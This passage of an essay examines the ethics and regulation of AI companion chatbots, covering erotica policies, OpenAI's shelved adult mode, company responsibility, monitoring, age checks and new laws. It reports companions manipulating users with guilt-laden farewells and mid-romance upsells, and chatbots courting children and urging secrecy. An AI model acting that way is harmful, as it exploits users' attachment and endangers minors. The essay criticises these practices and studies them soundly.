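The companion maker's position is also worse than the wine merchant's, because a companion can itself persuade the customer and a bottle of wine can't. Mill's case for letting sellers persuade assumes that customers can recognise a sales pitch and discount it. When a companion pleads with a user to stay at bedtime, it delivers the company's sales pitch in the voice of a friend or lover, and the user may never recognise it as one. This is a strong reason for rules against manipulative farewells and against characters trying to sell upgrades in the middle of a romance.

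OpenAI has accepted part of the point. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's commitment to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Mill had this sort of guarantee in mind, but he wanted the state to demand it. OpenAI made the commitment voluntarily and can withdraw it, and outsiders can't easily check whether the company has kept it.

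### What the companies allow

All the large companies refuse sexual content about children. They differ most over case 1, the case with the least evidence of harm.

OpenAI's usage policies contain no general ban on sexual content for adults. They forbid using its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", for sexualising children, or for exposing minors to graphic sexual material. OpenAI justifies these rules by citing people's right to safety, their privacy and the special protection that young people deserve, and doesn't mention decency.

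OpenAI's policies clearly forbid case 3. Case 2 is less clear, because "sexual violence" could mean planning a rape, describing one in fiction, or both. For case 4, the policies forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A private text companion based on a former partner confuses nobody, since the user knows what it is. But the policies also forbid compromising other people's privacy by profiling them or distributing their private information without authorisation, and uploading years of a former partner's letters might well count. For case 5, the policies ban using the services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, which should cover a developer who builds a clingy companion on OpenAI's model.

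OpenAI describes how its models should respond to such requests in a separate document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model not to produce erotica or depictions of non-consensual sex, except in appropriate contexts such as science, news or art. If a user asked for a steamy story about two people on a train, the model was supposed to write it without explicit detail. So OpenAI could leave adults free to ask for erotica and still have its model decline to write it, as the painter does.

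OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, including on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document has been reorganised around five values, including harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and quotes a passage on paternalism. Under this passage, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again, and may raise these considerations. It should not treat its own prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. This is close to Feinberg's soft paternalism. A companion that followed it could tell the user in case 5 that it was 3 a.m. and that they had wanted an early night, but it couldn't end the conversation because it expected them to be grateful later.

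The new Model Spec may also leave some room for conventional morality. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI added a default about following relevant social norms. A norm against swearing in a business letter is harmless enough, but if the same default made a model reluctant to write a gay romance for a user in a country where people disapprove of such stories, the company would be enforcing the prejudices that Hart accused Devlin of protecting.

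Anthropic and Google have been stricter about case 1. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbade sexually explicit content for everyone, expressly including erotic chats. It gave no separate reason for the rule, only a general aim of balancing useful applications against possible harms. Google's 2024 policy on generative AI prohibited content made for pornography or sexual gratification, with possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic content. Google said the limits on its Gemini app were meant to avoid "real-world harm or offense". Avoiding offence is a weak reason to refuse an adult who asked for a sexual reply in private.

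Character.AI has allowed adults romance but not graphic descriptions of sex, and has refused non-consensual sexual content. In November 2025 it closed open-ended chat to under-18s, citing questions from regulators and safety experts. Replika, which is for adults only, has gone further and sold erotic roleplay. When its maker, Luka, restored the feature in 2023, the company's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, justified the decision by citing the loss users had suffered. This was also an argument from harm, but in favour of allowing the content.

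xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to adopting Mill's principle. Its 2025 policy left people free to use its Grok chatbot as they saw fit if they obeyed the law, did no harm and respected its safeguards. It forbade pornographic likenesses of real people and the sexualisation of children. That July it released Ani, an animated companion that would flirt and undress. But a rule against harm is worth little if the product doesn't follow it. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that Grok generated illegal child sexual abuse material when users asked for it, and that people could still create sexualised images of others without their consent after xAI issued a fix.

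Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the passages were mistaken and removed them. It allowed romantic roleplay for adults. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

### OpenAI's plan for adult erotica

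OpenAI came close to moving ChatGPT from the stricter group to the more permissive one. After it published the first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode". In early 2025, OpenAI narrowed its absolute ban to cover only sexual content involving minors. Its stated reason, quoted by Wilkins in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, was "to maximize freedom for our users".

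OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to oppose going further. In an August 2025 podcast, an interviewer asked which tempting decisions the company had resisted, and he replied that it hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT yet. When she suggested that such an avatar would get people to spend time there, he answered, "Apparently, it does", according to 404 Media.

Two months later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, describes how Altman presented this as respect for adult users. Others saw a commercial motive. An expert on dating chatbots told O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, that ChatGPT subscriptions weren't earning much and that erotica would bring in "quick money".

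Critics of OpenAI's plan to allow erotic chats included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group. Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and feared the chats might damage young adults as well. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. He compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films. He said OpenAI would still refuse content that harmed others, treat users in a mental health crisis differently, and try to help users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic".

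Like Feinberg, Altman accepts the harm principle, makes an exception for people who may not be choosing freely, and rejects legal moralism. But Feinberg's theory is about what the state may punish, and a company doesn't have to be elected to decide what its AI will write. Altman's remark is a reply to someone who thinks OpenAI has a duty to uphold public morals. It is not a reason for OpenAI to sell erotica, just as a bookshop's freedom to stock pornography is not a reason to stock it.

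OpenAI did not launch the adult mode in December. IT Brief UK reported that Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, now expected to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. In January the company described in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) how it was introducing software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. In March it postponed the adult mode again. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* gives the official reason, that other improvements had higher priority.

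Later that month, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), from The Next Web, summarises the Financial Times's reporting. The company's advisers feared that erotic chats would create unhealthy attachments with serious effects on mental health, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". At the time, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Engineers struggled to make models produce explicit material after training them to avoid it. When they used data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some employees asked what this had to do with benefiting humanity, and some investors saw a risk to the company's reputation for a "relatively small upside".

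Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult content option still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

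### Harm, age checks, morality and money

The advisers warned of harm to users. Their warning deserves to be taken seriously, but it was an informed guess, because none of the published trials isolates sexual use. A legislator would need more than that to forbid erotica to every adult, but OpenAI was only deciding what to sell, and a company can reasonably wait for research. If OpenAI does the research, it should publish the results, including any that show a benefit.

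Age assurance is a problem about children, not the adults who would use the adult mode. The Next Web puts the error rate of OpenAI's age prediction at about 10%, and Axios puts it higher. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors and the software misclassifies 10% of each group. It would let 10 minors into the adult mode and shut 90 adults out.

Unless its predictions improve, OpenAI can reduce the number of minors it treats as adults only by treating more adults as minors. OpenAI has said that when it is unsure, it will apply the rules for under-18s and let adults prove their age. Adults do this through an outside company, Persona, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. IT Brief UK reports that the check matches the user's face to an identity document, and that the material is typically deleted within seven days. Most adults may find this acceptable, but it is harder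 to accept for a married man who wants to write gay erotica and has never told anybody.

Hardly anyone inside OpenAI seems to have called erotica immoral. The employees' question about the company's mission comes closest, but a person can think writing erotica is a poor use of talented engineers without thinking it immoral. Outside critics such as the National Center on Sexual Exploitation have moral objections to pornography, though they usually describe them as concerns about harm, as Harcourt would predict.

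The business reasons may well have mattered most. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection was decisive, and it is certainly the one a company can't ignore for long. Commercial motives had also counted in favour of the plan, so OpenAI could change its policy again if erotica began to look profitable. This is a weakness in relying on companies to protect users. Investors object to scandals, so they may never object to a product that slowly makes a few lonely people lonelier without causing one.

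### Are companies responsible for what their chatbots do?

Companies sometimes say that they can't answer for every conversation, because users write half of each one and the model's words are unpredictable. Voinea, Register and colleagues reject this defence in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026). The title refers to Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero shoots himself. After the novel appeared, there were reports of young men doing the same.

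They begin with the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that fiction is a game of make-believe. A novel is a prop in the game, like a cup that a child uses as a stethoscope. Readers can weep for a hero they know doesn't exist, and in the same way, someone can love a companion without believing that it is a person. One woman they mention compared her AI boyfriend to a romance novel. But unlike a novel, a chatbot responds, so the user and the model invent the story together.

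Their argument then runs as follows:

1. People who make something have a duty to take reasonable care to avoid harm that they can foresee and prevent.
2. Novelists can foresee little of how readers will react, and can't change a book once people have bought it. Their responsibility is therefore small.
3. Game developers can watch how people play and release updates, so they have more.
4. AI companies can monitor individual conversations, notice harmful patterns and change the chatbot at any time.
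5. They also design companions to blur the line between fiction and reality, for example by having them say that they missed the user, which makes some harms easier to foresee.
6. AI companies are therefore morally responsible for foreseeable kinds of harm, even though they can't predict or control every reply.

The argument's general point is persuasive. A brewery can't predict which customer will crash a car, but it knows that some will. Voinea and colleagues are careful to limit their claim to moral blame, not legal liability, and they don't expect companies to prevent every harm. But they think a company may have to withdraw its product if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them.

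The argument assumes harm without showing that there is any, so applying it to the five cases requires separate evidence. It gives a company no reason to refuse case 1 until someone finds that erotic roleplay hurts people. It is much stronger in case 5, because the company chose the features that prolong use and can measure their effects. It also offers an unexpected defence of case 2, because if users really do treat the exchange as fiction, there is less reason to think that a person who acts out a rape approves of rape.

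Companies can also do harm by changing a companion. Voinea and colleagues cite Replika's reduction of erotic roleplay as an example of a company intervening to prevent harm, but many users experienced it as a bereavement. Some of their proposals carry a similar risk. They suggest limiting memory and personalisation to reduce attachment, which could leave a housebound user with a companion that forgets her sister's name. They also suggest letting users see how often and how long they talk, which would help people who want to cut down and have almost no downside for anyone else.

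### The cost of monitoring

If companies are responsible because they can monitor conversations, they may conclude that they should monitor more of them. Voinea and colleagues recommend monitoring conversations in real time for signs of distress and harmful use. OpenAI already monitors activity with automated systems and human reviewers, as it explains in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). People tell companions about their affairs, fantasies and worst thoughts, often because they believe that no human is listening. Users who learn that a reviewer may read about their suicidal feelings might stop mentioning them, and the monitoring would then fail to detect the distress it was meant to catch.

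Because suicidal crises are rare, even fairly accurate detection software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a million people use a companion in a given week and one in a thousand is in crisis. If software detects 90% of these crises and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 900 people who are in danger and 9,990 who are not, so about eleven of every twelve alarms will be false.

Whether that is tolerable depends on how the company responds. If the companion pauses the story and offers a helpline number, nearly 10,000 people are briefly annoyed and 900 may get help. If an employee reads each conversation, nearly 10,000 people lose their privacy for no benefit to themselves. If the company calls the police, officers will visit some of these people because of a line in a tragic romance. So a company can reasonably let software check every conversation for signs of suicide, as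 long as it has people review only the few cases where a life seems to be at immediate risk and tells users that it does this.

No comparable argument supports monitoring case 1 or case 2. A false alarm exposes somebody's sexual fantasies, and even a correct one reveals only that an adult has been writing fiction. Monitoring for attachment raises a different problem, because a company could use the data it needs to help dependent users to identify which users would pay more to keep their companion. Mill's worry about interested sellers suggests a strict rule that a company may use such data to protect the user but not to set prices or prolong sessions.

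A company can learn much of what it needs to know without using real conversations. De Freitas and colleagues discovered manipulative farewells by having a language model pose as a user, and a company could test its own companions in the same way before releasing them. It could also pay volunteers to share their chats for research. Voinea and colleagues say that responsibility extends to risks a company could have anticipated from the design, so a company can't escape responsibility for such risks by choosing not to look for them. A developer who gives away a model for people to run at home can't monitor them or change the model afterwards, but can still test how it responds to a user who says goodnight.

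## Laws and bills, and the grounds they rest on

OpenAI can revive its plan for adult erotica whenever it likes, but legislators have begun to write rules that companies can't drop when the market changes. In 2026 they introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Most of the rules that have passed protect children. The American companion laws described below don't ban erotic roleplay between adults and chatbots, but some make adults prove their age first.

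The table shows the status of each law and bill in early December 2026. The last column gives the drafters' or supporters' stated reason, which may not be their only one.

| Rule | Status | Whom it protects | What it restricts | Ground stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve US state companion laws | Three in force, nine start in 2027 | All users, with extra rules for minors in most states | Hiding that a chatbot is AI; operating without a suicide protocol | Deception and harm to users |
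| California SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | Romance, flattery, claims of feeling, long sessions | Harm to children |
| New York S9051B | Signed 28 October 2026; starts 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | Twelve "unsafe" features | Harm to children |
| US GUARD Act | Passed a Senate committee in April 2026 | Minors, plus disclosure for everyone | Companions for minors | Harm to children |
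| UK plan | Announced June 2026 | Under-18s | Romantic companions and "intimate functionalities" | Harm to children |
| Australian codes | In force since March 2026 | Under-18s | Sexual and self-harm content without an age check | Harm to children |
| Italy's action against Replika | Order in 2023, €5 million fine in 2025 | Children, fragile adults and users' privacy | Unlawful use of personal data | Data protection and harm to vulnerable people |
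| EU AI Act | Manipulation ban since February 2025, disclosure since August 2026 | Everyone | Harmful manipulation; hiding that a chatbot is AI | Deception, impaired choice and harm |
| China's measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Obscene content; design that fosters dependence | Public morality, health and child protection |
| Michigan HB 4938 | In committee since September 2025 | The public | Distributing almost any sexual material online | Public morals |
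| Ohio HB 469 | In committee since October 2025 | People harmed by AI | Legal personhood for AI, including marriage | Accountability |
| Call to ban some sex robots | Magazine proposal | The public | Selling or owning robots that simulate non-consent | Bad habits, falling births and national security |

### The twelve state laws

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by the end of August. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

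All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Both duties cover adults, and soft paternalism supports both.

California requires the disclosure only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, so a woman who has spent two years building her own character on Replika may never see it. Washington goes further by requiring companies to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Read strictly, this rule could stop a character in case 1 from introducing himself as a carpenter from Spokane, even though the user invented him and nobody is deceived. A sensible regulator would exempt fiction the user has asked for.

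Every state except New York and Rhode Island added duties towards minors. These typically include blocking sexual content, giving parents controls, and not rewarding children with points for staying. Most apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Connecticut instead forbids a company to offer minors a companion if the company could foresee that the companion is *capable* of certain harmful exchanges. Almost any language model is capable of them if a user tries hard enough, so a cautious company might shut minors out altogether. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar test for that reason.

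### California's two laws

California's first companion law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. For users known to be minors, it required a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against both sexual images and messages telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. It did not clearly cover written sexual stories.

In September, Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16 and whose family is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". The companion also may not claim to be conscious, flatter the child excessively, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or ask for purchases to keep the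 relationship going. By default, it does not retain past conversations and limits use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. Independent auditors will check compliance.

The rule on romance came late and does not appear in *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in June. The analysis reports that some groups wanted a clear ban on simulating intimacy or friendship with children, and it suggests bringing the bill closer to New York's.

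The law can affect adults because a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. If a small company decides that age checks are too much trouble, the adult in case 1 loses the romance and the adult in case 5 has to stop after two hours. A company that keeps children out avoids most of the other duties but still has to check ages.

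### New York's twelve features

New York's new law covers any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, apart from narrow tools such as customer service bots, so it applies to general assistants as well as companion apps. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, only one of which concerns sex. Eight concern the chatbot seeming to be a person or to have a relationship with the user, such as claiming human emotions, offering personal opinions, flattering the user, or asking unprompted about the user's feelings. The other three are promoting self-harm or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, and putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety rules.

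A company may offer these features to adults only after using an approved method to confirm their age. One feature is the use of personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier. So from January, a New Yorker who wants a chatbot to remember yesterday's quarrel with her sister will have to show that she is over 18, even if she isn't using it for romance.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, which helped to write the bill, called it the strongest law of its kind in the country, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). In the same article, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that several of the categories are broad or undefined, and asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends". Her question is fair, because if a girl writes that her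 dog has died and the chatbot replies "I'm so sorry", it may have suggested that it feels something.

The law does very little for adults in case 5. Once a company has checked their age, the law lets it flatter them and make emotional appeals for as long as they keep paying. New York's earlier companion law still requires reminders and a suicide protocol for these adults, but neither would stop a companion from making them feel guilty for going to bed.

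### Bills in Congress

The GUARD Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. It would also require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are neither human nor qualified professionals. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it since.

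The House passed a package of child-safety measures in June. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with the Senate's versions leave the package's future unclear. For now, states are making most of the American rules.

### Britain, Australia and Italy

In June, the British government announced that it would bar under-16s from social media and under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots, and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. McStay reports the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's criticism that the plan targets content when the problem is design. A chatbot that never mentions sex can still tell a lonely teenager that no one else will understand them. British officials know about the problem, because the government's safety guidance for AI in schools already warns against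 products that imply they have emotions or try to build personal relationships with pupils.

Australia acted earlier. Industry bodies drafted codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered them. Since March 2026 the codes have required companion services to check ages before showing sexual material or content that encourages self-harm. Their stated purpose is to protect children, but they take their categories from Australia's classification scheme for films and publications. The statute behind that scheme requires classifiers to consider the standards of "morality, decency and propriety" that reasonable adults generally accept. Judgements about conventional morality therefore partly determine what counts as adult material, though adults can still see it after an age check.

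Italy used data protection law against Replika. After a 2023 order, the regulator fined the app's developer, Luka, €5 million in 2025 because it found that the company lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective age check. Neither finding depends on whether erotic roleplay is good or bad, and the regulator had not asked Luka to remove it.

### Europe and China also protect adults

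The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause them significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Regulators don't have to show that the company intended the effect. Since August 2026, companies must also make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

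Of these laws, this one comes closest to Feinberg's view of case 5, because it protects adults from manipulation and leaves them free to love a chatbot. However, it is hard to tell when harm is "significant". A companion that keeps someone talking for another minute by sounding hurt has probably not caused significant harm. If it does so every night for a year, it may have, but a regulator would need evidence of harm to that user or many like them.

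China's measures on humanlike AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, rest on several grounds. They ban obscene content, restrict design that fosters dependence, and add protections for minors. In a draft published in December 2025, China's internet regulator told companies not to make replacing social contact a design goal, to remind users after two hours to take a break, and not to obstruct anyone who wants to leave. A liberal could accept most of those rules. The rule about leaving is better than anything in New York's law, because it covers adults too.

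Of the rules in force, China's ban on obscenity most clearly restricts case 1 on moral grounds, since it covers an adult who asked for the scene and enjoyed it. Selling such material was already a crime under Chinese law. In 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of a companion app called Alien Chat to prison for producing obscene material for profit, because users' conversations with its characters had become sexual. The longer sentence was four years, and both developers appealed. Under the government's 2023 rules on generative AI, companies must also respect social morality and uphold "core socialist values", so the government openly gives reasons other than harm.

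### Michigan's bill on public morals

Legal moralism also has open supporters in the United States. In September 2025, six Republicans introduced the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4938* (2025), the "anticorruption of public morals act", which would ban the online distribution of material that "corrupts the public morals". According to The New York Sun's *Michigan Lawmakers To Consider Banning Online Pornography Entirely*, the bill covers anything whose primary purpose is sexual arousal, including stories and material generated by AI. A company that sent the text of case 1 to a user in Michigan would be distributing such material. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Michigan’s “Anticorruption of Public Morals Act* (2025) says the maximum penalty is 20 years in prison.

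The bill has almost no chance of becoming law in this form. BillTrack50 (2025) lists no action on it after the month it was introduced, and pending bills in Michigan lapse at the end of 2026. It would also conflict with the First Amendment, because most pornography is not obscene under the *Miller* test and adults have a right to see it. But the bill is useful for comparison because it shows what a law against companions looks like when its sponsors say plainly that they object to the sex.

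### Ohio and marriage to an AI

Ohio's House Bill 469 is less moralistic than headlines about it suggest. It declares AI systems non-sentient and denies them legal personhood, so that a company can't escape liability by blaming its AI. It also says that no AI can be a spouse. News From The States reports that the sponsor, Thad Claggett, readily called this part "amusing" and pointed to a woman in Japan who had just held a wedding with her AI boyfriend.

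Brown (2025), in *Sex Robots Are Here… and It's OK*, objects that no government recognises marriages to AI systems or is about to. She is right that the clause changes little, since marriage already requires two people who can consent. It also doesn't restrict anyone's private life, so an Ohioan could still hold a ceremony and call a chatbot her husband. The clause withholds a legal status with tax and inheritance rules designed for two people, and a state needs much less reason for that than for a ban. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) records committee hearings in October and November 2025, and FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025) shows no vote by either chamber.

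### Calls to ban robots that simulate non-consent

An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposes that states prohibit the sale and possession of robots or dolls that resemble minors or simulate non-consensual scenes. Congress has not enacted its proposed ban on childlike dolls, which would not cover dolls that look like adults.

The essay argues from consequences. It claims that people who practise on machines they can reprogram will lose the habits of consent and empathy, and that fewer of them will marry and have children, leaving the army short of recruits. The worry about recruits has little to do with simulated rape, since a user who preferred a cheerful and willing robot to marriage would have just as few children. The essay also cites British police figures showing that officers found images of child abuse in three-quarters of the cases where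 they seized a childlike doll and then searched more widely. Like the figures on people prosecuted for importing such dolls, these reveal little about other owners.

A ban on possession would be hard to enforce without searching homes. It also wouldn't cover case 2 as a text conversation unless legislators extended it to words. The extended ban would then face all the free-speech objections that a ban on a machine might avoid.

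### What *Paxton* permits

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Such material can be obscene for a child even though an adult has a right to see it. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that adults have no right to avoid proving their age, so the law burdens their speech only incidentally.

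The court therefore applied "intermediate scrutiny", under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, wanted "strict scrutiny", the usual test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. That test would have required Texas to show that no method less burdensome to adults would protect children as well.

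After *Paxton*, a state can very probably require age checks on an app that mainly sells sexual roleplay. The decision doesn't let a state keep that roleplay from adults who pass the check. It is unclear how far the decision covers a general assistant, where sex may be a tiny fraction of what people discuss and an age check on entry burdens every other use.

It gives even less support to most of New York's list, because flattery and remembering a quarrel are not obscene, even for minors. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors, and held that a state can't invent new categories of speech to keep from children just because it thinks the speech is harmful. A company could use that decision against New York.

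The state's best answer is that a chatbot's words may not be protected speech. The California committee's staff take this view, relying partly on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection may weaken as an AI system makes more of the choices itself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to accept Character.AI's free-speech defence at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, and the parties later settled. But this answer doesn't address the user's rights. *Stanley* protected a man's right to watch films, whoever made them, and a user who acts out a scene with a companion also writes part of it.

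### What age checks cost adults

The burden of an age check depends on the method. California's is the least burdensome for adults, because whoever sets up a phone or computer will enter the user's age, and each app will then receive only one of four age brackets, not the user's name. But a teenager who sets up his own phone can lie about his age.

Other methods are harder to fool but more intrusive. Companies can estimate age from a photograph of the user's face or ask for an identity document. Software can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old's face from a 19-year-old's, so companies often set the threshold several years above 18 and ask anyone who looks younger for more proof. Much of the burden therefore falls on adults in their early twenties, who use companions more than older people do. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that either doesn't depend on a government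 document or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the information immediately. These are good safeguards if companies follow them. In 2025 hackers obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 Discord users from a contractor, some of whom had sent them to prove their age.

An age check for an AI companion can link a person's identity to an interest in AI romance, whereas a shop assistant who glances at a driving licence usually forgets it. Some adults will give up the companion rather than risk that link. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 50 are minors. An age check keeps out 30 of the minors, and a tenth of the 950 adults leave rather than take it. About three adults then lose their companion for every minor kept out, and the other 855 adults have to give some evidence of age. The check may be worthwhile if the app is sending sexual messages to 13-year-olds, but may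 not be if the app is only remembering their homework.

The checks also miss many of the people they are meant to stop. City Journal, which favors more restriction, says that Pornhub's traffic in Louisiana fell by 80% after it began checking ages, but that most users switched to sites that ignored the law. When Florida's law took effect, demand there for software that hides a user's location rose by 1,150%, according to a company that reviews such software. The checks still have some value because they may put off a curious 11-year-old, even though a determined 16-year-old will get round them.

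### Is child protection sometimes a moral aim?

A politician who finds AI romance disgusting has good reason to talk about children instead, since hardly anyone opposes protecting them. Harcourt noticed the same incentive in older campaigns about vice. Nobody can be certain of a legislator's motives, but some signs can hint at them.

One sign of a law's grounds is how it treats adults. A law that leaves adults free once they have proved their age is probably not mainly meant to stop them from behaving immorally. California and New York both leave adults free in this way, but Michigan's bill would restrict them too. Its lead sponsor, Josh Schriver, said that his measures "defend children, safeguard our communities, and put families first", according to CBS News' *Michigan GOP bill aims to ban pornography online*. The headline of FOX 2's *'It’s killing our morality'* gives his other reason,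 and only that one explains why the bill would stop a 50-year-old from reading erotica. The bill also covers depictions of transgender people, which need not be sexual, according to the Woodhull Freedom Foundation.

Another sign is whether the rule follows the evidence of harm. Britain's plan puts romance first, although romance and sex came last among the reasons British teenagers gave for using companions. This could reflect a moral objection to teenagers having AI girlfriends. It could equally be politics, because, as McStay says, a ban on sexual roleplay is fairly easy to write and wins support from all sides. We could tell these explanations apart if good studies found that the roleplay is harmless and the late-night confiding is not, because ministers who cared only about harm would then change the rule.

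California's committee analysis includes both harm-based and moral reasons. It quotes researchers who fear that artificial intimacy "may reshape social norms around partnership", which is closer to Devlin's worry about shared morality than to an injury to any particular child. But it spends many more pages on suicides and on sexual approaches to children, and it also quotes the researchers on the benefits users report. The analysis doesn't seem to rely much on the fear about norms.

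Legislators can also extend a child-protection law to adults later. In 2013 Russia banned "propaganda" about "non-traditional sexual relations" aimed at minors, and in 2022 it extended the ban to audiences of all ages. American companion laws may not follow the same path, but the Russian case is a reason to watch for amendments that drop the reference to age and keep the list of forbidden content.

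A law can be justified even when its motive is clearly moral. Some campaigners against child labour probably thought idleness was a sin, but they were still right that factory work harmed children. If the evidence of harm is enough to support a rule by itself, the legislator's other motives don't matter much. They matter when the evidence is weak and something else has to explain why the rule passed.

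### The case for the laws, and the objection from civil liberties

The best argument for these laws starts with how bad the worst cases are. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies about reports from parents. The California committee's summary includes chatbots with adult personas that pursued romances with children and told them to keep this secret, and others that said they felt abandoned when a child wanted to leave. These are complaints, not findings, and nobody knows how common such exchanges are. But suicide is irreversible, and on Feinberg's sliding scale even a small risk of it justifies a modest restriction, particularly for people too young to consent to the risk.

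Supporters can add that companies acted late. Character.AI shut out minors and OpenAI introduced parental controls only after families had sued them. A law requires every company to take such steps, including those that have avoided publicity.

Critics mostly accept the aim but object to the means. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against moral panic and argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans have proved ineffective for social media. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Mullin (2026) objects to another Senate bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil-liberties groups consider the GUARD Act's language too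 broad. Brown fears that a ban on "sexual content" for minors would stop chatbots from answering questions about sexual health, and that adults would have to prove their identity to use any chatbot that can discuss sex.

These objections are strong against a broad list like New York's but weak against a suicide protocol. The worry about sexual health is serious, because a 15-year-old who is afraid to ask her parents about contraception may have nobody else to ask. California's law deals with part of this problem. It expressly lets companions give children information about abuse and neglect. Under the same law, a company should not alert a parent of a child who seems about to attempt suicide if doing so would put the child in serious danger.

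Legislators could also avoid many age checks by protecting everyone. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, asked California to apply SB 1119 to all users. Extending all of SB 1119 to adults would be a mistake, because it would take away their romance with companions. But nobody needs a companion that discourages them from taking a break or asks for money to continue the relationship, unless they have asked for a character like that. A rule against those practices could cover users of all ages without making anyone upload a photograph to prove their age.
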